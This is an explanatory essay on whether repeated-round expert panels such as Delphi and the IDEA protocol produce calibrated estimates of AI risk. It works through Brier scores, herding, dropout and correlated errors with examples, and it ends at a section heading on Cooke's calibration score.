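# Do repeated-round expert panels give calibrated estimates of AI risk?

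## Calibration, and how a repeated-round panel works

The Delphi method combines the judgments of many experts into one estimate. Each expert answers a question alone and anonymously, sees a summary of the group's answers, and answers again, over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the method around 1950 for military questions on which nobody had data. Medical researchers use it most today, and people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence have adopted it for much the same reason as the Air Force, a lack of data.

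A repeated-round panel publishes numerical estimates. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A reader who wants to act on one of those figures needs to know what would make 10% right and 1% or 40% wrong.

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. About one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, and about seven in ten of those given 70%. A single outcome can't show whether a panel's 10% estimate for an AI catastrophe was calibrated, because 10% is compatible with the catastrophe happening or not happening. To check the estimate, one has to find other questions on which the same people, or people using the same method, said 10%, and count how many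 of those events happened.

### Calibration, discrimination and agreement

A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example by giving 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't.

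Unlike calibration, consensus can be measured without knowing any outcomes, by comparing the experts' answers with one another. The table shows two invented panels answering the same ten yes-or-no questions, four of which turned out "yes".

| Question | Panel A (every member) | Panel B, median (lowest to highest) | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% (35–90%) | Yes |
| 2 | 10% | 20% (5–50%) | No |
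| 3 | 10% | 60% (25–80%) | Yes |
| 4 | 10% | 60% (40–95%) | Yes |
| 5 | 10% | 20% (2–40%) | No |
| 6 | 10% | 60% (30–85%) | No |
| 7 | 10% | 20% (10–60%) | No |
| 8 | 10% | 20% (5–45%) | Yes |
| 9 | 10% | 60% (20–90%) | No |
| 10 | 10% | 20% (1–35%) | No |

Panel A's members all gave a 10% probability to each of ten events, and four of the events happened. Their probabilities were far too low, and nothing in their answers would have warned a reader. Panel B's members disagreed on every question, once by 70 percentage points, but the panel's medians matched how often the events happened. Three of the five events with a median of 60% occurred, as did one of the five with a median of 20%. Ten questions is a small sample, but if 10% had been accurate, four or more of ten independent events would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for Panel A's result.

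The usual way to put a single figure on all this is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions, and lower is better. For Panel A, each of the four events that happened costs (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and each of the six that did not costs (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The average is

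(4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.33.

The same calculation gives Panel B a score of 0.20. A panel that had said 40% to everything would have scored 0.24, and comparing both panels with that score helps separate the effects of calibration and discrimination. Panel A scored 0.09 worse than the flat 40%, which is the square of its miscalibration (0.4 − 0.1). Panel B scored 0.04 better, all of it from discrimination. Its forecasts of 60% and 20% each differ from 40% by 0.2, and 0.2 squared is 0.04.

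Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 if they report 10%, 0.10 if they report 0%, and 0.13 if they report 30%.

### From the question to the group's answer

In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) matched each main feature of the method to a fault of committees that it was meant to correct. Anonymous answers reduce the influence of the dominant member, who tends to sway a group by talking the most, whether or not he knows the most. Controlled feedback, where the organisers decide what passes between panellists, cuts out irrelevant talk. A statistical group answer, normally the median of the final round, means that no panellist has to give in to the others. Dalkey considered it normal for opinions to still differ at the end.

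In *Delphi Process*, Brown (1968) goes through the rounds using a question adapted from a 1964 RAND study: what will the world's population be in 2000?

In the first round, each panellist writes down an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4, before seeing anyone else's estimate. The organisers then work out the median and the interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of the estimates.

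In the second round the panellists see those statistics, revise their estimates if they wish, and give reasons. Panellists with low estimates cited birth control, growing prosperity, and deaths from war and disease, while those with high estimates cited medical advances and better farming. In the variant Dalkey describes, only panellists whose answers are far from the median have to justify them.

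In the third round, panellists receive the new median and range with a summary of the reasons on both sides, and say which arguments fail to convince them and why. By this stage the population panel was estimating birth and death rates separately. Its members expected the death rate to fall from 19 per thousand to somewhere between 10 and 17, and the birth rate from 36 per thousand to somewhere between 15 and 26. At the extremes, these ranges imply anything from a slowly shrinking population to one growing by 1.6% a year. The exchange had not settled the matter, but it had shown where the panellists disagreed.

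The fourth round adds the counter-arguments, and each panellist gives a final estimate. The median of these becomes the group's answer.

Organisers vary almost every part of this procedure. They may show panellists the group's numbers, its reasons, or both. The choice matters a good deal because panellists who see only the numbers don't learn why others chose them. Moving towards the group's answer because it is the group's, without new evidence, is called herding. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) reports that panels end when answers stop changing, when they agree, or after a number of rounds fixed in advance. Stopping at agreement makes sense for a medical panel drawing up a reporting guideline, since agreement is a large part of its purpose. It is an odd rule for a forecasting panel, and would have stopped Panel A after one round.

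Reporting the mean instead of the median can nearly double the published figure. Suppose seven panellists put the chance of some disaster at 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 30 and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is about 19%. If the highest estimate then falls from 60% to 30% and the lowest rises from 2% to 5%, the mean drops to 15% but the median stays at 10%. Answers about AI catastrophe tend to be lopsided like the first set, with a few much higher than the rest, and the 2026 figures from Saeri and colleagues are means.

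The organisers have a usable group answer as soon as the first round closes. Dalkey (1969) explains in *The Delphi Method* that, even before any feedback, the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the panel. If the truth lies above the median, for example, everyone below the median is further off. When the answers fall on both sides of the truth, the median is generally closer than more than half of the panel. This second advantage never arises for a yes-or-no event, because the outcome counts as 0 or 1 and no answer can lie beyond it. The first-round average, meaning the mean or median of the independent answers, is therefore the baseline that later rounds must improve on. It is also much quicker to get. RAND's 1964 panels answered four questionnaires spaced about two months apart.

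### The bombing estimate

According to Khodyakov and colleagues, the Delphi method grew out of the "Prediction Study", a project RAND began in 1948 to give the Air Force more reliable forecasts of how technology would affect warfare. The project's early work was mainly on the statistics of combining separate opinions. Dalkey wrote in 1969 that he and his colleague Olaf Helmer added rounds of feedback in 1953, but heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* dates the secret report on their first experiment to November 1951. RAND released the results in 1962, and Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) was the first journal article on the method. Khodyakov and colleagues counted 19,831 Delphi articles up to May 2022, of which 627 examined or explained the method and the rest used it.

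The experiment of the early 1950s had seven panellists: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, summarises their task as estimating how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time. The panellists filled in five questionnaires about a week apart. The organisers interviewed each expert after the first questionnaire to retrace the reasoning behind the number, and again after the third to clear up ambiguities.

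The first answers ran from 50 bombs to 5,000. By Mukherjee's figures, the last-round answers ran from 167 to 360, and the median had risen from 200 to 276. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. Brown, writing at RAND, puts the final ratio at about 3, which is still a large drop.

This large narrowing measures only convergence, because the true answer was never known. If it was 1,000, the experts moved from a range that included it to one that excluded it. Brown adds that the experts chose quite distinct targets, with only the steel industry common to all of them, so they came close to agreeing on how many bombs it would take while differing on what to bomb. Perhaps several sound routes led to a similar total, which would be reassuring, or perhaps the totals drew together because each expert kept hearing about the others' totals. We can't tell which from the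 final range.

Dalkey and Helmer aimed for the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. In Dalkey's 1969 account, a group answer is reliable if a second group of equally competent experts would give a similar one. Two panels that share a mistaken assumption would easily pass that test. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most of RAND's experiments, a wide first-round spread of answers narrowed with every further round. For questions whose answers nobody can check, Dalkey wrote in 1967, "all we can say is that opinions do converge".

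### Other methods, and the trouble with AI risk

Several alternatives to the Delphi method are meant to give estimates a firmer basis than convergence among experts. Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how accurate and informative they are on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. A superforecaster panel uses generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, whereas a Delphi panel usually uses domain experts.

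Finding out which of these methods is best calibrated requires questions that resolve, meaning that their outcomes become known and the forecasts can be scored. Even long-range questions can resolve. RAND's population question looked 36 years ahead, but people were always going to count the world's population in 2000. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are harder to score because the event is also rare and unprecedented. Telling a true 10% risk from a true 1% risk by counting outcomes takes about thirty comparable cases (at 10% each, thirty in a row would pass without an event only about 4% of the time), and we have no earlier cases of a world building advanced AI.

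The Brier score also penalizes large relative errors only slightly when events are rare. If the true frequency is 1%, a forecaster who says 10% can expect to score only 0.008 worse than one who says 1%, but the tenfold difference matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. For now, frequencies are available only for other questions, mostly about nearer-term and more ordinary events. A good record on those questions supports a 10% estimate for catastrophe only to the extent that the same forecasting skill applies to catastrophe.

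## The case that feedback rounds improve a panel's estimates

A first-round average uses only part of what a panel knows. Each member has reduced facts, guesses and half-remembered cases to one number, and averaging the numbers doesn't show members the facts behind them. Defenders of feedback rounds think a panel can recover some of that knowledge if its members see one another's answers, and preferably the reasons for them, before answering again.

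Dalkey pointed out in 1967 that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one of its members. It also has at least as much misinformation, which he thought people usually overlooked. Whether a group beats an individual therefore depends on how the organisers combine what the members know. Putting everyone in a room is the obvious method, but it often disappoints. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) collects the research on why. People in groups defer to dominant members and may put unity ahead of getting the answer right. They also dwell on what everybody already knows and fail to mention facts that only they have, even though those facts are the main reason for assembling a panel.

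When panellists in an anonymous written round read someone's reasons for putting a risk at 20%, they can't tell whether the writer is a famous professor or a graduate student, so they can judge the estimate only by the argument.

### Who holds and who moves

Bolger and colleagues argue that for a group's estimate to improve, the less accurate panellists have to move towards the more accurate ones more than the reverse, a pattern they call "virtuous opinion change". In his 1969 study, Dalkey found that "holdouts", who kept their first answer after seeing the group's, tended to be closer to the truth from the start than "swingers", who changed theirs. The natural explanation is that people who know the subject have grounds for their answer and won't drop it merely because others differ, whereas people who guessed have less reason to keep theirs.

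In a small trial reported in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. The expert stuck to their own judgment and objected to all three. But the trial tested only one person, who did not face a majority that disagreed.

Suppose five panellists estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will stop a country's card payments for at least a day within five years. They answer 2, 4, 8, 20 and 40%. The panellist at 20% used to test the security of payment systems and knows that most of the country's banks depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could take them all down. Suppose too that a person with all the panel's information would answer 20%. The three lowest panellists assumed that the banks' systems would fail separately.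 The panellist at 40% overlooked the words "at least a day" and counted outages of a few minutes.

After the panellists read each other's reasons, the informed panellist stays at 20% and the others each move halfway towards that figure. The answers become 11, 12, 14, 20 and 30%, and the median rises from 8% to 14% without the organisers having to work out who the informed panellist was.

This happy result depends on what the others move towards. The table compares it with three other ways the second round could go.

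| What happens in the second round | Answers (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First round, for comparison) | 2, 4, 8, 20, 40 | 8 | 14.8 |
| The informed panellist stays and the others move halfway to 20% | 11, 12, 14, 20, 30 | 14 | 17.4 |
| The informed panellist stays and the others move halfway to the mean | 8.4, 9.4, 11.4, 20, 27.4 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| The informed panellist stays and the others move halfway to the median | 5, 6, 8, 20, 24 | 8 | 12.6 |
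| The 2% panellist stays and the others move halfway to 2% | 2, 3, 5, 11, 21 | 5 | 8.4 |

If the panellists see only the median and drift towards it, the median stays at 8% and the mean gets worse. The median doesn't move because, as Dalkey had noticed, it changes only when somebody crosses it. Moving towards the mean does help a little in this example, even if nobody gives a reason, because the informed panellist's estimate is above the mean and doesn't come down. Dalkey's simplest account of improvement works the same way: if the holdouts are more accurate than the group as a whole, and the swingers move towards the group's average, the average shifts towards the holdouts.

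In the last row, a panellist with a bad answer holds firm and pulls the median down from 8% to 5%. The argument for feedback therefore depends on the more confident panellists also being the more knowledgeable ones. The gap between the highest and lowest answers halves in all of these second rounds, from 38 percentage points to 19, so an organiser couldn't tell the best case from the worst by watching the answers converge.

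Dalkey's simple account didn't explain all the improvement he saw. Among panellists equally far from the median, those who were further from the true answer moved more, although nobody had shown them the true answer. He described two forces, a strong "pull of the median" and a weaker "pull of the true". He suggested that feedback brought out information panellists hadn't used in their first answers, but admitted that he couldn't explain how from his data. Perhaps people who half suspected that their first number was a poor guess were more willing to change it. The same idea made him relaxed about including less knowledgeable people, since they were more likely to improve between rounds and any of them might know something that the best-informed member didn't.

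### The conditions defenders attach

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright report that Delphi groups outperformed averages of independent answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. This is the figure most favourable to feedback rounds. But they also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original concept. That makes it hard to generalise about Delphi, so it matters what kind of panel defenders of feedback rounds have in mind.

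Supporters of feedback rounds want panellists to see reasons as well as numbers. Bolger and colleagues expect written reasons to help the less accurate panellists move towards the more accurate. The payment example suggests why, since the tester's 20% looks like any other guess without the reasons behind it. But Dalkey found no gain in accuracy from sharing reasons in his own experiments, which is a problem for this view. He thought this was because the students had only been adding opinions to other opinions, and that hard facts might work better.

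They also want a varied panel, because people with the same training are likely to have missed the same facts. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise recruiting about 10 to 20 people who differ in specialism, education, age and background. They consider publications, experience and colleagues' recommendations very poor guides to who will judge well, so an organiser who invites only the most eminent experts could easily leave out the payments tester.

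Each panellist added for variety gives the others more reasoning to read. Bolger and colleagues warn that overloaded panellists may fall back on mental shortcuts or stop trying to reason the matter out. This is a real worry for the panel of 272 that Saeri and colleagues ran, because nobody could be expected to weigh that many people's reasons. The organisers used language models to help summarise the written comments. Summaries are easier to read, but they can leave out a comment that should have changed panellists' minds.

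On this view, a few rounds are enough because panellists give their useful reasons early. In one RAND experiment, second-round answers were more accurate than fourth-round answers, though Dalkey couldn't tell whether the panellists had run out of information or were tired.

Finally, the organisers should report disagreement rather than press for agreement. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every expert's final estimate next to the group's, and discussing outlying answers rather than deleting them, unless they are plainly impossible. In the payment example, three of the five panellists began at 8% or below, so pressure to agree would have fallen on the one person who knew about the shared supplier.

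### The IDEA protocol

Several groups working on AI risk now use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi that builds in most of these conditions. The protocol grew out of the Australian government's requests for better decisions on biosecurity, and its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011.

In the first step, the experts investigate the question and answer it privately. They may consult anyone except one another. If the question is about a quantity, such as the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals next year, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the two bounds. Asking for the extremes first keeps experts from anchoring on their best guess.

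The organisers then convert everyone's range to the same level of confidence, typically 80% or 90%, by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion. Take an expert whose best guess is 20 attacks and who is 60% sure that the number lies between 10 and 40. The 80% range is then

20 − 10 × (80/60) to 20 + 20 × (80/60),

or about 7 to 47. It may seem odd to ask people for their own confidence level only to convert it, but Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this makes experts less overconfident. When the question is the probability of a single event, the experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best figure. This spares them from having to say how confident they are in a degree of confidence.

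Next, the experts discuss their estimates. They see a chart of all the estimates under code names, and a facilitator asks about the differences between them, for instance what could make the true figure very high. Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold back background data until this stage, so that nobody anchors on it in the first round. They say the purpose of discussion is "not to reach consensus but to resolve linguistic ambiguity", and also to share evidence and think critically. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these, usually by taking the mean.

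Hemming and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave a first estimate of 0.5 or lower, but the other's was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their estimates, including the one with the extreme figure, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Using the first-round median instead of the mean would have achieved most of this improvement without a second round. The median can't have been above 0.5, because only one expert's estimate was higher than that.

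IDEA differs from classical Delphi mainly in that the experts talk to each other. Dalkey concluded that face-to-face discussion made group estimates worse more often than not, but Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding one discussion stage to a standard Delphi makes the answers more accurate. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because IDEA experts make private estimates before and after the discussion and don't have to agree, although Dalkey once tried a similar arrangement without clear benefit. Discussion also removes some of the anonymity, because code names hide who gave which number but everyone in a live meeting can hear who is arguing for what.

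Not seeking consensus is less novel, since Dalkey didn't seek it either. Saeri and colleagues, though, still describe Delphi as a method that "builds consensus".

The protocol also requires a lot of work from its experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a two-round IDEA panel of nine cybersecurity experts. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, for a single ransomware scenario. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

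### Why AI risk seems to suit feedback rounds

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a lack of data as the reason for using formal methods such as Delphi on AI risk, the same reason the Air Force turned to expert panels. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 specialists and call expert judgment invaluable where data are limited. They add that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. A lack of data is a reason to consult experts, but it does not by itself justify repeated rounds.

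A better argument for a second round is that expertise is scattered. According to Jackson and colleagues, the workshop's participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both AI and the field at risk, and that such people are very rare. A panel can try to combine the two kinds of knowledge. For example, a malware specialist might give an AI-assisted attack a 5% chance because she believes AI systems can't yet write the difficult part of the code. An AI researcher knows that they can, but also says 5% because he assumes companies' defences would stop the attack. She knows how weak those defences are. After exchanging reasons, both might sensibly say 20%.

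This mechanism differs from the one in which panelists with good answers hold them and the others move, because neither of these two started with a good answer. The better estimate lies outside the range of their first answers, so no average of those answers could have reached it. If the feedback had included only numbers, they would have learned that they agreed.

Defenders also point out that the terms in AI questions are vague. Saeri and colleagues argue that rounds reduce "artificial disagreement", in which experts differ only because they interpret a definition differently. Written reasons can also show that a rating is unreliable, which the numbers alone would not reveal. Several experts in their study explained that their scores for risks to the welfare of AI systems reflected uncertainty about how to apply the severity scale, which didn't list AI systems among the things that could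 suffer harm. The organisers left that risk off their main chart.

A second round doesn't always clear up a misunderstanding. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI system's help, if a given test problem were the hardest the system could solve. For each of five problems, the experts had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss the answers and two and a half to revise them. The discussion evidently didn't correct two experts who had misread the question. Conversations after the workshop confirmed their mistake, and the organisers had to discard their answers.

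## The case that feedback rounds produce agreement rather than accuracy

In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) recommended that governments and companies stop using the Delphi method. The Air Force funded the report, which he wrote for RAND, where the method was developed. His main criticism, repeated in the 1975 book version, was that Delphi panels reach "specious consensus". He considered consensus authentic if panellists had learned from one another and reached a better understanding through argument. If they had changed their answers mainly because they saw the group's statistics, he thought their agreement meant very little.

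He compared Delphi to an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to drift, and people who watch it alone give very different estimates of how far. When Sherif put them in groups of two or three, their estimates converged within about three rounds, even though the light had not moved. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Sherif's subjects heard each other's answers and had no reasons to exchange, but the experiment does show that people can converge when there is nothing to learn.

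Sackman also cited a Delphi panel of seven that tried to predict the 1952 US presidential election. After four rounds, its members converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost heavily to Dwight Eisenhower. One wrong forecast is weak evidence about calibration, and Sackman doesn't say what the panelists first predicted, so the rounds may not have caused the error. He admitted that his verdict on Delphi studies in general was "suggested, but not proven".

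The psychologist Fred Woudenberg was less favourable to Delphi in 1991, after reviewing 14 studies that compared it with other ways of pooling judgment. Häder's *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996) quotes his finding that accuracy depended largely on things other than the method, such as the group leader's skill, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions. Woudenberg also thought the method's reliability could "hardly be expected to exist", although its inventors wanted the most reliable consensus they could get. His review doesn't directly contradict the 12-to-2 tally in Delphi's favour, because that tally covers comparisons with plain averages, while Woudenberg mainly compared Delphi with other kinds of group. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group procedures.

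### Why panellists move

A panellist who goes from 40% to 24% after seeing a median of 8% may have learned something. She may instead have given in to the majority, got tired of the exercise, or decided that the median is probably a better guess than her own. The organisers see the same 16-point drop in each case.

New evidence is the only feedback that necessarily gives a panel information about the question itself. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, compared it with feedback about the group's answers, using 20 general-knowledge questions. More detailed statistics about those answers did not make people more accurate, but adding a relevant fact to the statistics did.

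Anonymity was supposed to remove social pressure. Brown quotes two of Delphi's early advocates as saying that it reduces the "bandwagon effect". But a panellist whose answer is far from the median still knows that it is, and in many panels only outliers have to justify their answers in writing. Sackman saw this as a penalty for disagreeing.

Fatigue also pushes panellists toward agreement. Sackman timed himself as a panellist on a 207-question Delphi about home communications. He finished in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds a question, and had no confidence in the answers. He thought that by the third or fourth round even stubborn panellists would give way to spare everyone another pass through the same questions. The temptation to do so is strongest where the organisers have promised to stop once the panel agrees.

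It can be rational for a panellist to treat the group's answer as the best guess. In the card-payments example, the five panellists answered 2, 4, 8, 20 and 40%. If the one at 40% sees all five answers and believes that the others know as much as she does and made their mistakes independently, her best estimate is the mean, 14.8%. If the others reason in the same way, all five will say 14.8% in the second round. The panel is then unanimous, but the organisers could have calculated 14.8% from the first-round answers without a second round.

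This kind of deference also depends on the group's number being trustworthy. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, found that most panellists moved towards falsified feedback, even though they had more than enough mathematics for the task. Sackman makes a similar point with a 1938 survey about the size of the US Communist Party. When 246 people estimated its membership with no information, the middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to a million. After they saw past figures that were five times too high, 76% answered between 150,000 and 200,000, when the real number was about 35,000. They had good reason to believe figures that looked official, so this wasn't conformity, but their answers were still tightly clustered and badly wrong.

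Fish, MacLennan and colleagues asked patients and clinicians in three cancer studies why they had changed their ratings of which treatment outcomes mattered (*"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, 2020). The most common reason, at 23%, was having had time to reflect, which doesn't require feedback. Another 21% of the reasons concerned seeing things from someone else's point of view, and about two-thirds of those mentioned other participants' scores. What patients care about is relevant to a surgeon's ratings, but it is less clear what a forecaster learns from finding out that other forecasters said 8%. People who gave in to pressure also may not have noticed, or may not have wanted to say so.

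### What happens to the error when the spread shrinks

Suppose instead that all five panellists in the payments example move halfway to the median of 8%, including the payments tester at 20%, who held firm in the earlier version. Their new estimates are 5, 6, 8, 14 and 24%. The gap between the highest and lowest again halves and the median is still 8%, so the panel looks more certain of the same answer.

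There is an exact relation between a group's error and its spread:

(mean − truth)² = average of (answer − truth)² − average of (answer − mean)².

The squared error of a panel's mean estimate equals the panellists' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Each panellist's error is the difference between their estimate and the mean, plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms disappear because the differences from the mean add up to zero.

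The table applies this to the payments panel, with the payments tester's 20% taken as the truth. The last three columns are in squared percentage points.

| Second round | Answers (%) | Mean (%) | Average individual error | Spread | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First round, for comparison) | 2, 4, 8, 20, 40 | 14.8 | 224.8 | 197.8 | 27.0 |
| All move halfway to the mean | 8.4, 9.4, 11.4, 17.4, 27.4 | 14.8 | 76.5 | 49.4 | 27.0 |
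| All move halfway to the median | 5, 6, 8, 14, 24 | 11.4 | 123.4 | 49.4 | 74.0 |

When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the average individual error falls by two-thirds, but the error of the mean stays the same because the mean hasn't moved. The individual improvement comes entirely from the reduced spread. An organiser could truthfully announce that the panellists had become much more accurate, even though they had only done part of the averaging that the organisers were going to do anyway.

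Moving to the median is worse. The average panellist still gets closer to the truth, but the panel's mean falls from 14.8% to 11.4% and its squared error nearly triples. The mean falls because the answers are lopsided, as they tend to be for AI catastrophe, with the median well below the mean. If the truth had been 5%, the same movement would have reduced the mean's error.

The relation also holds when the true value is an outcome of 0 or 1, so it applies directly to Brier scores. Evidence that individual panellists improved therefore does not by itself show that feedback helped the group. The relation also does not make disagreement valuable for its own sake, because adding a panellist with a wild answer increases both the spread and the average individual error.

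### Errors that everyone shares

If nobody on the payments panel had known that the banks shared a supplier, no number of rounds would have revealed it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016), feedback even made errors worse on questions that many people answered confidently and wrongly.

Shared errors also limit what an average can achieve before any feedback. Suppose that each of n experts makes errors that average out to zero over many questions, with variance s², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

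s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The variance of the panel's average is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², divided by n². If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is s²/n, so the average of twenty experts has a twentieth of the variance of a single expert. If r is 0.3, the variance for twenty experts is 6.7/20 of s², or about a third, which is about the same as for three independent experts.

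Recruiting more people hardly helps when their errors are correlated. If each expert's error has variance s² and any two experts' errors have correlation r, the variance of the panel's average never falls below rs². With r at 0.3, no panel can do better than about 3.3 independent experts, and a panel of 272, like that of Saeri and colleagues, would already be at that limit. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because we can't measure the experts' errors in forecasting AI catastrophe without knowing the outcomes. But people who read the same papers and work for the same few laboratories surely share some mistakes.

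Feedback can make the problem harder to see. If the twenty experts all move halfway to their mean, each expert's error variance falls to about half of s², while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to about 0.65. These changes cancel out in the formula, so the variance of the average stays the same. Anyone who treated the twenty closer answers as independent would think the panel's average far more precise than it is.

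### Dropout and consensus thresholds

A panel can also reach agreement without anyone changing an answer. If the payments panellist at 40% gets tired of defending that figure and leaves, the remaining answers are 2, 4, 8 and 20%. The range drops from 38 percentage points to 18, about as much as when everybody moved halfway. The median falls from 8% to 6%, and the mean from 14.8% to 8.5%.

*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a review of medical panels, warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, which would exaggerate the final consensus. It is hard to say how often this happens because panels seldom report why people left. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* found that most of the studies it covered did not discuss the reasons.

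The damage is greater when organisers define consensus by a cut-off. The protocol *Development of a core outcome set for congenital pulmonary airway malformations* uses a typical rule, under which the panel agrees to include an item if at least 70% of members rate it 7 or higher out of 9 and fewer than 15% rate it 3 or lower. If 13 of 20 panellists rate an item 8 and the other seven rate it 5, only 65% are in favour and there is no consensus. If three of those seven then leave, 13 of 17 are in favour, or 76%, and the panel has reached consensus without any remaining member changing a rating.

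The same protocol excludes people who miss a round's deadline from later rounds. Its organisers sensibly plan to compare the scores of people who leave and people who stay, but with three leavers this check would detect only a very large difference. Organisers who stop at the first round that passes the threshold add a further bias, because they never find out whether agreement would have fallen in later rounds.

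Dropout can't explain all the agreement panels reach. In the three surveys that Fish and colleagues studied, more items met the threshold in the second round than in the first. The survey that lost the fewest people (9%) had the biggest rise, from 9 items to 13, while the one that lost the most (31%) went from 11 to 13. In these surveys, people changing their scores probably mattered more than people dropping out.

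Even a careful measure of consensus partly reflects how willing the panellists are to conform. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi*, simulated Delphi surveys with more and less stubborn experts, and seven of the nine measures depended heavily on that stubbornness. The interquartile range was less affected, but it varied with the size of the panel. So if one AI panel ends with a narrower range than another, its members may have been more willing to conform, or the panels may have differed in size.

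### The defenders' reply

Defenders of feedback rounds can accept this arithmetic. They reply that narrowing is harmless as long as nobody reads the final spread as a measure of uncertainty. A final range of 5% to 24% describes how far apart five people's best guesses are, and the panel could be wrong by much more than that. Organisers who want to report uncertainty can ask each expert for a range, as in the IDEA protocol, and publish the first-round answers beside the final ones.

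In tests that Häder reports, panels of 20 and 32 people spent three rounds estimating the results of population surveys, on 58 tasks in all. The middle 80% of their final answers included the true figure on only 62% of the tasks, so a reader who took that range for an 80% interval would have been overconfident. The group's error shrank over the rounds on 63% of the tasks, which gives some support to defenders of feedback rounds, but it grew on most of the rest.

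Readers may find the warning hard to heed, because many organisers present agreement as the result. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that develops group consensus and uses it "as a form of evidence". The reply also addresses only the spread of estimates. If the panel's central estimate moves the wrong way, as the mean did when the payments panellists drifted towards their median, publishing the first-round answers would show readers the movement but not which figure to believe.

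## The case for weighting experts by tested accuracy

If the organisers of the payments panel had known which panellist to trust, they could have stopped after the first round and published that person's estimate of 20%. Feedback rounds are only an indirect way to find the best-informed panellist. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed the more direct approach of testing the experts.

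In Cooke's classical model, experts answer the target questions that the organisers care about, and also seed questions from their own field, which the organisers can check. Experts who do well on the seed questions are given more weight on the target questions, regardless of their reputation. Cooke writes in *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

The method doesn't require experts to agree. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, argue that agreement among experts comes from science itself and that a panel can't produce it. Instead, the people who commission the panel agree in advance on how to combine the answers and commit to accepting the result. The experts usually meet to discuss the issues but then answer separately, normally with no second round.

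### The calibration score

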